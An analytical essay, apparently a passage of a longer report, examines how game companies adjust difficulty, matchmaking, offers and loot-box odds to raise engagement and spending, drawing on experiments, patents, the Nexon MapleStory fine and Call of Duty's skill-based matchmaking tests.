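The "up to 9%" in the paper's abstract is the largest of these twelve figures. Xue and colleagues attribute the weaker first phase to a lack of data, since they had changed parts of the game after collecting some of it. The results come from a randomised test on real players, so they are much stronger evidence than the simulated gains EA researchers reported for EOMM in the same year.

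Spending did not change by a statistically significant amount. Xue and colleagues suggest that the system mostly retained players who were close to quitting, and that such players rarely buy anything. But they give no revenue figures or margins of error, so spending may have risen or fallen slightly.

The reported results also leave out how often the treated players won, so one can't tell whether people played more because easier boards kept them in the game or because harder boards made them retry. The tables give only totals for each group, so the gain could come from more people staying or from the same people playing longer. Nobody appears to have asked the players whether they enjoyed the game more or were glad of the extra time they spent on it.

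### What happens when a company only makes the game easier

A later experiment removes some of this doubt, because the company running it could lower the difficulty but never raise it. Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025), in *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*, analysed data from another match-three game, whose maker they do not name. The game is free but limits progress. Players have at most five lives and get one back every 30 minutes. From level 40, a "gate" every 20 levels makes them wait five days or pay the equivalent of a dollar. They can also buy extras that make a round easier. The company expected harder rounds to bring in more money, and across the first 100 levels players did spend more readily on harder rounds, but they also quit more often on them.

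The experiment covered about 330,000 people who had passed level 20 and then played fewer than 20 rounds in a week. The company assigned 41.8 percent of them to easier boards and left the rest at the default difficulty. Every midnight it checked how many rounds each player in the easier group had played over the past seven days. Those just under 20 rounds got a 20 percent higher chance of finding pieces of the same colour together. Those who had played five rounds or fewer got double the default chance, along with 45 percent more special pieces.

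The table compares the two groups on their first day in the experiment and shows how many came back afterwards.

| | Default difficulty | Easier boards |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds won | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Rounds per player | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| New levels passed per player | 0.78 | 1.53 |
| Played the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Played within 7 days | 64.3% | 66.8% |
| Played within 14 days | 74.3% | 76.3% |

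Within a month, the treated players had been active on about one more day, played about ten more rounds, and reached level 44 on average instead of level 42. Ascarza and colleagues put the overall rise in engagement at about 20 percent.

Spending rose too, starting on the first day. Rounds in which someone paid real money rose from 5.7 to 6.9 per thousand players. The chance of paying in a given round stayed at about 0.13 percent, so the rise came from people playing more rounds. The use of extras fell from 2.3 to 2.0 percent of rounds, and the use of coins, which players can buy but also get free at the start, fell as well. The abstract's claim that an easier game "significantly decreases purchases" in a round is therefore true of extras and coins but not of real money.

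In rounds played while a gate blocked the way, the chance of a player spending real money rose from 0.105 to 0.124 percent. Ascarza and colleagues think a run of progress makes people more eager to continue. This comparison is less reliable than the others because easier boards also change who arrives at a gate and who keeps playing there.

The paper gives two estimates of the added revenue, 7 and 8 cents per player over 30 days. About a fifth comes from advertising and the rest from purchases. At the assumed $4.21 per purchase, the purchase revenue amounts to around 15 extra purchases per thousand players. The paper lists advertising revenue as 1.4 cents per round, but ten extra rounds would then bring in 14 cents, more than the whole estimate. Its other assumptions, $7 per thousand advertisements and one advertisement every five rounds, give 0.14 cents per round, which fits the total.

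EA's test found no such rise in revenue. The two experiments do not contradict each other, because they changed the difficulty for different groups of players and chose it in different ways. An effect of a few cents per player is also easy to miss in a smaller test, and Xue and colleagues do not say how many people took part in theirs.

With easier boards, people who had already bought something before level 20 brought in more than twice the average extra revenue, although their playing time did not increase more than anyone else's. People who had failed the same level many times responded with more play than average, but not with more spending, except at gates. A company that used these results to raise revenue would therefore start with the earlier buyers, rather than with the stuck players it would help first if it wanted to relieve frustration.

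Columbia Business School, where Netzer teaches, concludes from the experiment that companies should make games easier for players at risk of leaving. The experiment supports that advice for one game and for players who had become less active. It did not test the effect on people who play a lot, some of whom may want a challenge. Ascarza and colleagues also leave open how players behave once the normal difficulty returns, and whether easy boards keep them from improving.

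### Adjusting difficulty by the clock

Mi and Gao (2025), in *Engagement-Oriented Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment*, tried adjusting difficulty directly in response to falling play time. If someone plays less and less while stuck on one challenge, the program treats that challenge as too hard and makes it easier. If play time falls from one challenge to the next, the program treats the game as having become too easy. Mi and Gao advise against altering a player's visible attributes, because this would reveal the adjustment.

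In one study, 100 people aged 19 to 29 played games in seven genres, each in three versions: one with fixed difficulty, one that adjusted only the computer's overall skill, and one that adjusted many separate settings. Over six weeks, participants played the third version longest and gave it the highest scores on a questionnaire about absorption, flow and similar states. The questionnaire adds people's own reports to the measured play time, but someone can be absorbed in a game and later wish they had stopped sooner.

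The statistics are weaker than the sample size suggests. For both play time and questionnaire scores, Mi and Gao report a test statistic of 14, the highest possible value for ranking three versions across seven genres, so they seem to have compared seven genre averages rather than 100 people. The result shows that the versions came out in the same order in every genre, but not how consistently individuals preferred one. Their measure of how well the difficulty suited players did not differ significantly between versions in the same overall test.

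### The class action over EA's sports games

Many players suspected that EA also adjusted difficulty in its sports games, where they play against each other and spend far more money. On November 9, 2020, three California residents sued the company in federal court. Their complaint, *Zajonc et al. v. Electronic Arts Inc* (2020), covers the 2017 to 2021 editions of FIFA, Madden NFL and NHL, and concentrates on Ultimate Team, a mode in which people assemble a team from cards that represent real athletes, each with a rating out of 99. They can buy Player Packs of random cards, and the best cards are very rare.

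The plaintiffs alleged that EA secretly adjusted the difficulty during matches, so that an athlete rated 90 sometimes performed like a worse one. They said this would make users think their team was weaker than it was and buy more packs. They also argued that a sports simulation with hidden adjustment is worth less than one without it, which would make everyone who bought the games a victim. Only one of the three plaintiffs said he had bought packs.

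The complaint relied mainly on an EA patent, which describes difficulty changes that are "undetectable by a user" and that lengthen play. The complaint included no measurements from matches and no program code. It alleged that EA adjusted difficulty because more engagement leads directly to more spending. EA's own published test had found that people played more, with no detectable change in spending, although the test used a puzzle game with no packs to sell.

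EA denied the claim. According to EA's *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment*, the company gave the plaintiffs detailed technical information and let them speak with its engineers, and this confirmed that Ultimate Team contained no such adjustment. PocketGamer.biz's *'Dynamic Difficulty' class-action lawsuit against EA gets dropped* reported that the plaintiffs voluntarily withdrew the case on February 11, 2021.

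No court ruled on the facts, and the public explanation for the withdrawal comes from EA. But the plaintiffs' lawyers would have had good reason to continue if the engineers' answers had helped their case, so their decision to stop is better evidence for EA's account than its denial alone. Players' suspicion was still understandable, because EA owned the patent and its researchers had written that the company used such a system in several games, and players couldn't check which ones.

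### Does an easier game serve the player?

One argument for secretly making a puzzle game easier is that its difficulty is arbitrary, so a company that gives someone an easier board takes nothing from anyone. In the experiment that Ascarza and colleagues analysed, the treated players won half of their rounds instead of about a third, got further, and needed fewer extras. They could stop whenever they liked, and more of them chose to come back. Secrecy may even benefit players if knowing about the help would spoil the win, and many parents let a small child win at cards for similar reasons.

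The help can be seen as exploitative because the company gave it to people who had played fewer than 20 rounds in a week, whether or not they were frustrated. Some of them may have decided to play less, and the easier boards worked against that decision. The help faded as players returned, because anyone who reached 20 rounds in a week went back to the default difficulty. A player could easily mistake the earlier wins for growing skill and the later losses for bad luck. The extra progress also brought players to gates that the company had built, where they were more willing to pay.

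Both arguments rely on the same measurements but differ on what the players would say if they knew about the easier boards. A company could find out by telling a random half of the treated players, or by giving them a switch to turn the help off. If most left it on and kept playing, the charge of exploitation would be much weaker. If many turned it off or quit, the company would learn that its retention gain depended on players not knowing.

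The answer also depends on whether the software can make the game harder. A rule that can only make it easier gives players at least one clear benefit, more wins for the same effort. But EA's program could give a struggling player an easy board or a contented player a hard one, and extra rounds from either counted equally toward its objective.

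## Matches, offers and item odds designed to raise spending

Getting people to play more does not always get them to spend more, as EA found with its puzzle game. A company can also try to raise spending directly, through the opponents it picks, the prices it shows and the odds in its paid lotteries. Patents describe such designs in detail. There is less evidence about what companies have done, and some of it suggests that clever pricing earns them very little.

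### A matchmaker that advertises the shop

In May 2015 Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty, applied for a patent on a "system and method for driving microtransactions in multiplayer video games." The US patent office granted it in October 2017 as number 9,789,406. Bhat's *Patent reveals Activision uses matchmaking to encourage players to buy more microtransactions* reports that Call of Duty had by then been selling boxes of random items for about three years. Some of the boxes held weapons with different statistics, so players could want an opponent's weapon for its performance as well as its looks.

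The first claim, which RPX's *System and method for driving microtransactions in multiplayer video games* reproduces, has four steps:

1. The software picks an item that a player doesn't own but might want, going by the player's recorded preferences or by how useful the item is at a particular level.
2. It finds a second player who has the item.
3. It puts the two in the same match because one may want the item and the other has it.
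4. It records in the first player's profile whether they bought the item.

After enough matches, the company could use data from the last step to learn which kinds of opponent lead players to buy which items. Activision's original application, also on RPX, claimed a match made "to encourage purchase of the in-game item by the first player." The granted claim drops that phrase and adds the record of purchases, though the title and abstract still make the purpose clear.

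The patent's description gives the example of a junior player who wants to become an expert sniper. The software works this out from the player's profile and arranges a match with a highly skilled sniper. The junior player may then want to buy the same rifle. The software can also look up which items are on sale, find expert players who use them, and match those experts with players who don't.

CharlieIntel's *Additional details on Activision's new matchmaking patent* reproduces more of the patent's text. The matchmaker scores each possible match on variables such as skill, connection delay, waiting time and the presence of friends. A designer can raise or lower each variable's weight, or set it to zero. The player's profile may include past purchases, gender and income level.

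A small change in a matchmaker's weights can make it favor a possible sale over an even match. Suppose it rates how close two players are in skill from 0 to 1, and adds a bonus if the opponent owns an item the player may want. One possible opponent rates 0.9 on skill and doesn't own the item, and another rates 0.6 and does. With a bonus of 0.2, the matchmaker picks the first opponent, who scores 0.9 against the second's 0.8. With a bonus of 0.4, it picks the second, who now scores 1.0, and the player gets a less even match with no sign of why.

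In the patent, the software may also place a player who has bought a weapon in a match that suits the weapon especially well, so that the player thinks the money was well spent and buys again. In one claim in the application, the software chooses the match by checking how well earlier games of the same type went with the item.

This part of the design is harder to defend than the sniper example, because the match chosen for the buyer gives misleading evidence about the weapon. An expert with a good rifle at least shows what the rifle can do, as an advertisement might. Suppose a weapon wins 60 percent of matches on one map and 45 percent on nine others. Its average over all ten is 46.5 percent, but a buyer who plays first on the good map will form a much higher opinion of it, and may buy the next weapon because of results that the company selected.

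In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the patent is written evidence of intent, and the influence would probably be covert. The patent does suggest showing players a description of their next match, but its example lists details such as delay, map and average skill, and doesn't mention the shop. Much of the rest of the patent describes ordinary matchmaking, such as shortening waits and giving easier opponents to players on a losing streak.

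When journalists wrote about the patent in October 2017, Activision told them that a research team "working independently from our game studios" had filed it as an exploratory patent. *Activision Patent Encourages Microtransaction Spending Through Matchmaking* (Gwaltney, 2017) quotes the company as saying, "It has not been implemented in-game." PC Gamer's *Activision wins patent that uses matchmaking to make you want to buy* reported that Bungie, the studio behind the Activision-published game Destiny, also denied using the technology.

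The patent proves that Activision had worked out this design by 2015 and thought it worth protecting. But many patents in the game industry never reach a product (Wawro, 2017, *Activision patents matchmaking tech that can push players to buy upgrades*). Activision's denial could only cover games up to October 2017, and players had no way to check it. Program code, match records or sworn testimony could settle whether Activision used the design, but the press reports contain none of these.

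### Thirteen patents on selling

Activision's patent is one of the 13 that King and colleagues reviewed in 2019. They searched Google Patents for documents containing both "microtransaction" and "game", which returned 429 results. They excluded 401 that they judged from their titles to cover only the technical side of payment, and another 15 that closely resembled patents already in the set. Nine of the remaining 13 belonged to Kabam, two to Activision, and one each to NetEase and Aftershock.

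Twelve of the patents describe software that tailors offers to each player based on data such as past purchases, available funds, progress in the game, and the items the player owns or likes. If a player has never bought anything, the software can use the purchase records of similar players to estimate what that player would pay.

| Company | Design |
|---|---|
| NetEase | Find non-paying players who behave like paying ones, and show them offers at the price level those players accept |
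| Kabam | Raise the price of a bundle for players who enjoy the items and seem less sensitive to cost |
| Kabam | Set the odds of a mystery box according to how much the player has spent |
| Kabam | Sell a shorter wait without disclosing how much shorter |
| Aftershock | Make an offer worth less as more players accept it, to create urgency |
| Activision | Send personalised promotions, with more offers to those who play often, lose or quit |

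Another Kabam patent describes a cycle of buying and spending gems, which players can buy with real money. The game offers a premium item to anyone who reaches a balance of 3,000 gems within 48 hours. When the time is up, it offers a second premium item to anyone who has no more than 1,000. A player who started with 1,000 gems, bought 2,000 and then spent them is back at the starting balance, and the game can make the first offer again.

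King and colleagues compare this kind of selling to rubber banding, except that the software adjusts prices to the player's willingness to pay. A driver who keeps losing can improve by learning the track, but practice won't lower a price based on the player's own spending. Refusing to buy might lower it, if the game gives discounts to people who have stopped buying, and a company has good reason to keep players from finding that out.

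Personalisation also makes it harder for players to work out the odds by pooling their results. If a mystery box has the same odds for everyone, a thousand players who each open ten boxes can estimate those odds from ten thousand results. If the odds depend on spending, the average of those results may not match any player's odds. An ordinary slot machine is more predictable because its long-run payout has to meet regulators' standards whoever is playing.

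The review then compared these designs with Australian consumer law and the terms of use of 12 game companies. Under that law, customers can demand a refund for a major problem, which includes anything that would have stopped them from buying had they known about it. Sellers must also give buyers full title and undisturbed possession, and may not create a false impression of price, value or quality.

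The companies' terms conflict with much of this. Under them, purchases are final, with narrow exceptions such as mistaken charges. The terms also state that virtual currency has no value and that players get a limited, revocable licence to use items.

A mystery box whose odds depend on past spending could well have a major problem in the legal sense, because some buyers would refuse it if they knew how the odds were set. A company could reply that it sold the entertainment "as is", and that there is no recognised quality standard for a virtual sword. King and colleagues accept that this makes the law hard to apply. Official advice to Australian consumers mostly covers unauthorised purchases, such as a child's use of a parent's credit card, and contains little for someone who meant to buy an item and then felt cheated.

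The closest precedent in the review is an Australian Federal Court ruling that Valve, which runs the online game shop Steam, misled customers about their rights by telling them they could not get refunds. Valve had to pay A$3 million. The case was about downloaded games, but it established that a foreign company selling digital goods to Australians must follow Australian consumer law.

### What happens when companies change their prices

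Tailored offers appear in released games as well as in patents. Game Developer, a trade publication, describes two from the mobile game Clash Royale. One was a bundle designed to look like good value, for a player who had bought before but not recently. The other was a chest of cards with altered odds, guaranteed to contain at least 106 copies of the bat card, for a player very close to upgrading bats. These examples show careful targeting, but not whether the offers made money.

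In the largest published pricing test in games, varying the discount on bulk purchases had almost no effect on profit (Wawro, 2016, *Big discounts on bulk IAP buys in mobile games barely affect earnings*). Economists from the University of Chicago ran the test with King Digital, the maker of Candy Crush Saga, on more than 14 million players, who could buy gold bars, a virtual currency, more cheaply in bulk. For three months the economists randomly varied the discount on large purchases, from 9 percent to more than 70 percent. Prices then returned to normal, and the economists tracked what players did for another two months.

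Compared with the standard discount, three progressively deeper discounts raised the quantity sold by 6.7, 11.2 and 44.9 percent. Revenue stayed essentially the same because the lower average price offset the extra sales. For the deepest discount, that means the average price fell by about 31 percent. Profit hardly changed either, since an extra gold bar costs almost nothing to produce.

Even the deepest discounts brought in almost no new customers, and nearly all of the response came from people who were already buying. Infrequent buyers responded more than frequent ones, and a very large discount on big purchases may have discouraged people who only wanted to make a small purchase.

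King Digital could not find a discount that noticeably raised its income, despite an enormous sample and full control over its prices. The test covered a very wide range of discounts, which makes it less likely that prices were simply near the best level, where small changes make little difference. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that many players had a rough budget and bought as much gold as it allowed. Those players would have benefited from the deeper discounts. The experiment did not test prices tailored to individuals, since everyone in a group got the same discount.

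In *Price Discrimination and Big Data* (2021), Pape, Helmers and colleagues estimated how much individual prices would add to a game developer's profit. They used two weeks of records from about 300,000 players of a match-three game, with gates like those in the game that Ascarza and colleagues studied. A key to a gate cost about a dollar. Pape and colleagues used experimental variation in the data to model how players respond to prices, then simulated the developer's profit at different prices.

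The most profitable single price would have raised profit by 340 percent, compared with 347 percent if the developer had charged each player the most they were willing to pay. Personalised pricing would therefore have produced about 2 percent more profit than the single price. Both approaches would also have shifted value from players to the developer. A campaign against personalised prices alone would have done little for these players, because the single price could have cost them nearly as much.

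The developer's original prices were far from the best, perhaps because the game was only three months old and the company was still learning. Nobody paid the simulated prices. Personalisation may have brought only a small gain because these players behaved short-sightedly. The result may not carry over to other products, since Pape and colleagues cite a study of a digital recruiting company in which personalised prices brought substantial returns.

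Other kinds of offer have raised spending in live games. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a six-month experiment that gave promotions to some randomly chosen users of a free game. The promotions increased revenue and the share of users who paid, and the researchers found no evidence that buyers were merely shifting purchases they would have made anyway. *Results of a massive experiment on virtual currency endowments and money demand* reports that a larger free starting balance led players to buy more currency. King Digital's experiment changed the bulk discount, which mattered mainly to people who had already decided to pay. A first promotion or a free balance may raise spending more because it reaches people before they have decided to pay.

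### MapleStory's hidden odds

On January 3, 2024, the Korea Fair Trade Commission fined Nexon, South Korea's largest game company by sales, 11.642 billion won (about $8.9 million) over paid random items in MapleStory and Bubble Fighter. Nexon had changed the items' odds rather than their prices. The legal basis was Korea's law on consumer protection in electronic commerce, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Unfair Probability Items... Nexon Hit with 'Largest Ever' 11.6 Billion Won Fine*. The decision is much stronger evidence than a patent, because a regulator investigated a product that people had paid for.

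The main item was the Cube, which randomly resets the bonus properties of a character's equipment. Nexon introduced it to the online role-playing game MapleStory in May 2010, according to *Korean FTC Fines Nexon US$8.8 Million for Allegedly Manipulating Draw Odds* (Hodgkins, 2024). Each Cube cost about 2,000 won ($1.50), according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *MapleStory publisher Nexon fined record $8.9 million for misleading loot box mechanics*, and players who didn't like the result could buy another.

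KED Global reported that the commission found Nexon had lowered the odds of results players wanted, some of them to zero, without notice. The conduct ran from 2010 to 2021, according to *South Korean gaming giant Nexon slapped with antitrust sanctions for deceptive practices* (Lee, 2024). For nearly ten years from August 2011, players could not get certain popular combinations, in which the same property appears several times on one piece of equipment. The commission also found that Nexon had told players in 2011 that Cubes still worked the same way.

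The Black Cube, a version of the Cube that Nexon released in July 2013, at first had a 1.8 percent chance of raising equipment to the highest grade. Nexon cut the chance to 1.4 percent by the end of that year and to 1 percent in January 2016. The average number of Cubes needed for one success is 1 divided by the chance, so it rose from about 56 to 100. At 2,000 won per Cube, the average cost of a success rose from about 111,000 won to 200,000, an 80 percent increase that the listed price did not reflect. Some combinations were impossible to get, however many Cubes a player bought.

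Players could easily have mistaken these changes for bad luck. One player would have to use about 1,900 Cubes, costing 3.8 million won, to have a four-in-five chance of statistically distinguishing odds of 1 percent from odds of 1.8 percent. A few hundred players could do it by pooling their results, though, because Nexon gave everyone the same odds, whereas Kabam's mystery-box patent proposes personalising them. The commission's case was about numbers that Nexon had chosen and concealed, and it did not depend on software that learned from players.

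Nexon objected that the commission had not sufficiently accepted its explanations. The Asia Business Daily reported that, about a week after the decision, Nexon announced it would stop selling Cubes and let players reset their equipment with currency earned in the game. It also sued in the Seoul High Court to cancel the fine. The case was still open in late October 2026, according to *Nexon's "random item" lawsuit drags on* (Jeong, 2026), a report on the Korean news site Newsway. The judges had closed arguments twice and planned to rule on September 2, but reopened the case and set another hearing for October 28.

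Players have already received some money back. The Korea Consumer Agency mediated on behalf of about 5,800 of them, and Nexon accepted its decision, according to Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025). The payments came to about 21.9 billion won, nearly twice the fine, and also went to players who had not applied. Another player sued to recover the purchase price, and in November 2024 South Korea's Supreme Court upheld a 5 percent refund.

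### Current rules on odds, currencies and offers

While Nexon was changing its odds, Korean law did not require games to publish them, so the commission had to rely on a general ban on deceiving customers. Games have had to publish their odds since March 2024, according to the Korean law firm Hwawoo. In December 2024 the National Assembly also passed an amendment that provides for triple damages in civil suits over random items and shifts the burden of proof on fault from players to the company, which holds nearly all the evidence.

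Enforcement is harder when the company is abroad. In July 2026, Korea's game regulator warned players about a foreign game that had not displayed its odds (Moon, 2026, *Regulator catches foreign game violating duty to display random-item odds*). The authorities had served notice through the official gazette, and the game faced limits on distribution if its operator did not comply.

Publishing odds also doesn't limit how games time their offers. In *"Lured by a 300% effect"*, a report in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, Heo (2026) quotes a player who bought an item after a pop-up promised a "300% effect" for one hour only. The game then showed buyers a second offer with a "3000% effect", which the player also bought. The player described deciding to stop, then buying again with ten minutes left. This is one person's account, but it resembles the timed and escalating offers in the patents,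 and every number in such an offer could be accurate.

In January 2025, the developer of Genshin Impact agreed to pay $20 million to settle a US Federal Trade Commission case alleging children's privacy violations and misleading marketing. The settlement requires the company to disclose its loot box odds and the exchange rates between its virtual currencies, and bars it from selling loot boxes to children under 16 without a parent's consent. The settlement applies only to this company and did not establish whether the allegations were true.

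Virtual currencies can hide what an item costs. Suppose a game sells gems only in packs of 1,000 for €10, and an item costs 1,100 gems. The item seems to cost €11, but a player with no gems has to spend €20 and is left with 900 gems that are useful only for another purchase. In March 2025 the European Union's network of national consumer authorities published principles aimed at such practices. Under the principles, companies should show prices in real money, should not force people to buy more currency than they need, and should respect the 14-day right to withdraw from a purchase. They should also take account of children's vulnerability when designing games. The principles explain how the authorities interpret existing law and are not themselves binding.

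EU law already requires online sellers to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. This rule would cover some of Kabam's designs, but not a matchmaker like the one in Activision's patent, which changes who the player is matched with rather than the price. A regulator would first have to discover that such a matchmaker was in use, then challenge it under the broader ban on unfair commercial practices.

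The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative design, addictive features and personalised marketing across online services. Its 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of that year. *EU Tightens Loot Box Rules… Korean Developers Face Risk* (Cheon, 2026) reports that in October the EU was pursuing new legislation on loot boxes (paid random items) and on game designs that induce spending. The act is not yet law. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree on any proposal, and companies would then normally get time to comply.

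## Call of Duty's experiments with skill-based matchmaking

Activision's 2015 patent describes a matchmaker that helps sell weapons. The matchmaker that the company says it uses in the Call of Duty shooters is much more conventional. Activision's *Matchmaking Series* (2024), a white paper on the role of skill, reports an experiment on half of the North American players of Modern Warfare III. The results suggest that matching by skill improves retention and is better for most players but worse for the best ones.

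### Connection, waiting time and skill

Call of Duty's matchmaking gives the most weight to connection quality, followed by waiting time. Skill is one of several other factors, along with recently played maps and modes, controller type, platform and voice chat. Purchases are not on Activision's list of factors, but outsiders have only the company's word that the list is complete.

Activision bases a player's skill rating on how well they do compared with everyone else in the match, including their own teammates. The white paper does not name the measure of performance behind the rating, but it explains why some obvious ones fail. Total kills don't account for how often a player died. If kills are divided by deaths, players can get easier opponents by killing their own characters to lower their rating. Counting only deaths caused by enemies fixes that, but a player with ten kills and one death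 still gets the same score whether they played the whole match or only the last minute.

Every five seconds, the software tries to form matches from the people waiting. It can't check every possible group, since 300 people could form about 9 × 10^20 groups of 12. So it starts with people who are close in location and skill and use similar controls, then applies two limits on skill.

The first limit is a range of acceptable skill for each search, measured in percentiles. Everyone in a group has to fall within everyone else's range. In one of Activision's examples, a player at 0.65 has a range of 0.55 to 0.75. The software admits a player at 0.575 but rejects one at 0.5, even though 0.65 is within the rejected player's range. The second limit caps the skill gap between the best and worst players in the group.

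Both limits loosen as a search goes on, and they loosen faster than the limit on connection quality. The same settings can therefore produce a close match on a busy evening and a very uneven one at four in the morning. The size of the limits and how fast they loosen vary by game mode, and Activision does not publish either.

When the group is complete, the software divides it into two teams whose total skill is as close as possible. Twelve people who queued alone can form two teams of six in 462 ways, and the software tries them all. Even a small imbalance has a large effect on who wins. If eleven players are exactly average and the twelfth is at the 80th percentile, that player's team has a better than 70 percent chance of winning.

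Friends of very different ability are harder to place in a match. If a player at the 99th percentile queues with an average friend, opponents who suit one of them will be too strong or too weak for the other. The software aims for a skill level between theirs and looks for other mixed groups to put them with.

### The 2024 test

In an A/B test in early 2024, Activision loosened the skill limits in matchmaking for half of Modern Warfare III's players in North America and kept the usual settings for the other half. It called this the Deprioritize Skill Test because skill still counted, but less than usual. After a month, Activision sorted the players with looser limits into ten equal groups by skill and compared them with the control group.

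| Measure | Effect of looser skill limits |
|---|---|
| Players returning within 14 days | Down for 90% of players, up for the top 10% |
| Quitting during a match | Up for 80%, down for the top 10% |
| One-sided matches in Team Deathmatch | Up for everyone |
| Kills per minute | Down for the bottom 20–30%, no significant change for the next 60%, up for the top 10% |

A match counted as one-sided if one team won by more than 30 points. Score per minute, which also includes objectives, followed much the same pattern as kills.

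When Activision loosened skill-based matching, fewer players came back than in the control group in nine of the ten skill groups. PC Gamer's *Activision secretly experimented on 50% of Call of Duty players* overstated this finding by reporting that over 90 percent of the players with looser matching played less. Most players in those nine groups may have behaved exactly as they would have anyway.

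Activision also ran the opposite test in Modern Warfare III. With tighter limits, quitting fell for 90 percent of players, and weaker players got more kills and points. Results got worse for highly skilled players, and Activision did not adopt the change. A company that only wanted to minimise quitting, and counted every player equally, might well have adopted it. Activision says it was looking for a balance. It may have worried about longer waits, or given more weight to the best players because they play more, but the white paper has no figures to show whether either was the reason.

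Similar tests went back about five years. In Modern Warfare (2019), looser matching reduced the number of people playing and increased quitting. Activision then tried loosening the limits for everyone except the weakest quarter of players, who kept their usual protection. The number of players still fell within two weeks, and total hours played also fell.

Activision did not tell players about the 2024 test until it published the white paper that July. The secrecy made the result more reliable, because many Call of Duty players blame skill-based matchmaking for their bad matches and might have felt better about any opponents they met if they had known they were getting less of it. But if Activision interpreted the results correctly, it also gave most players in the treatment group a month of worse matches without asking them.

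### What the measurements say about players' interests

Activision acknowledges that "there is no direct measure for 'fun'". It relies on how long people keep playing, how often they quit matches, what they say in surveys and how their matches turn out.

The case that most players are better off with skill-based matchmaking is fairly strong, because several different measurements agree. Retention alone would be poor evidence of enjoyment, but someone who quits halfway through a match is reacting to that match, and people are unlikely to quit more often because they are enjoying themselves more. The weakest players also got fewer kills and placed lower on the scoreboard when skill matching was loosened.

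The link to enjoyment is still indirect. Activision says that quitting and one-sided matches are correlated with lower "fun" ratings in its surveys, but it does not report survey results from the test itself. A measure correlated with enjoyment in ordinary play may not remain so when the company changes the matches. For example, the top tenth of players also had more one-sided matches, yet they quit less and came back more, presumably because they were winning them.

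Some other omissions make the size of the effect hard to judge:

- Activision calls the fall in returning players significant and says that it "may appear small", but its text never gives a figure. Nor does it say how many people took part.
- Looser limits should shorten waits and improve connections, which players also care about. The white paper reports neither for the test.
- The results do not include spending, so they cannot show whether the company gained or lost money.

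Activision grouped players by their average skill measured during the test, so the treatment could have affected which group a player was in. Ratings that take opponents into account should keep this problem small, but using skill measured before the test would have avoided it.

A larger difficulty is that players affect each other's matches. Friends from different halves of the experiment can play together, and Activision mentions that this complicates the analysis. If strangers from the two halves could also meet, one control player's usual limits would have constrained the whole group, because everyone has to fit everyone else's range. The treated players would then have had closer matches than under a full rollout, and the test would have understated the effect. In *Call of Duty Matchmaking Intel* (2024), Activision scheduled a separate paper on experimental methods for that fall.

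The averages can also hide players whose preferences differ from those of the rest of their group. Some casual players say they are tired of having to concentrate in every match and would prefer a mix of easy wins and heavy defeats. Skill-based matchmaking could leave a player of average ability with that preference worse off, even if it benefits average players as a group. The published results divide players only by ability, so they don't measure how common this preference is.

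Skill-based matchmaking conflicts much more clearly with the interests of the best players. Activision says that using skill in matchmaking gives 80 to 90 percent of players a higher finishing position. The average position in a match of 12 is always 6.5, so if most players finish higher, the rest must finish lower. For example, if everyone plays equally often and 90 percent of players finish a third of a place higher on average, the other 10 percent must finish an average of three places lower.

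The white paper also compares two Call of Duty games, one whose matchmaking gave little weight to skill and one whose matchmaking gave it more. Players in the bottom tenth by skill finished in the lower half of a Team Deathmatch close to 90 percent of the time in the first game and about 75 percent of the time in the second. Even in the second game, the strongest players kept a large advantage. The two games differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

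Strong players therefore have a reason to want looser matching, but the weaker opponents it gives them tend to leave. In the two-level model by Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei, the policy that maximised total play favoured strong players and gave them weak opponents. In Call of Duty, looser matching lowered the number of players who returned, so the company's interest in retention favoured the weaker majority. Which players benefit from an engagement objective seems to depend on how people react to losing.

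Activision tested only looser and tighter limits, not a system like EOMM that can choose uneven matches on purpose. Its results therefore don't show that even matches are best for retention.

### The predicted spiral

Activision argues that looser matching would eventually hurt the best players too. The weakest players would leave first, and the next weakest would then lose more often and leave as well. After enough rounds of this, players who used to be in the top tenth would be only average among those who remain, and would start to quit as average players do now.

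The 2024 test showed only the first step, in which fewer of the weaker players returned. The later steps are predictions, and whether they would matter depends on the effect size, which Activision left out. If a game has 1,000 players, no one in the top 100 leaves and no one new joins, then 800 of the other 900 would have to leave before the lowest-ranked player in the top 100 fell to the middle of the population. Even a fall from the top tenth to the top fifth would require 500 of them to leave.

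If looser matching drives away an extra 1 percent of those 900 players every two weeks, it takes about three years for 500 to leave, while a new Call of Duty game comes out roughly every year. At an extra 5 percent, it takes about seven months. Activision expected the population to "erode rapidly in the span of a few months" if it removed skill from matchmaking completely, but it did not publish the calculation behind this.

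Some forces also work against a spiral. New players join, and the players who remain are closer to each other in skill than the original population was, so random matches among them would tend to be less uneven.

A summary on the Call of Duty website cites older games in the series as evidence, because most of the players still active in them are highly skilled. But it adds that those games have similar matchmaking systems. If so, considering skill in matchmaking did not keep less skilled players from leaving, and casual players may have moved on to newer games.

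The 2019 test that protected the weakest quarter of players is better evidence. It took those players out of the looser system, which left the next weakest at the bottom, and the number of players fell again, as it would in the second step of the spiral. However, Activision did not break down this result by skill, so the players who left may not have been those at the new bottom.

### Black Ops 7 and Modern Warfare 4

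In 2024, Activision said it had considered a playlist that ignored skill, but that weaker players would be unlikely to use it. In October 2025, Treyarch, the Activision studio behind Black Ops 7, added a playlist called Open Moshpit on the third day of the game's public trial, with "drastically reduced" consideration of skill. It had the same maps and modes as the ordinary playlist, and players could choose between the two.

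Before the trial ended, Treyarch's *Beta Takeaways* (2025) announced that matchmaking in the finished game would consider skill only minimally by default. Treyarch said it felt strongly about giving players "a more varied experience" and that the trial had been a chance to test this. The announcement did not mention the 2024 findings or include results comparing the two playlists.

Competition may have influenced the decision. GamesRadar+'s *Activision finally gives in and confirms Call of Duty Black Ops 7* placed it in the context of pressure from EA's rival shooter Battlefield 6. Activision may also have concluded that years of complaints about matchmaking were doing it more harm than uneven matches would. Either way, it adopted a default that its own experiment had linked to lower retention, so it did not base the decision on engagement measurements alone.

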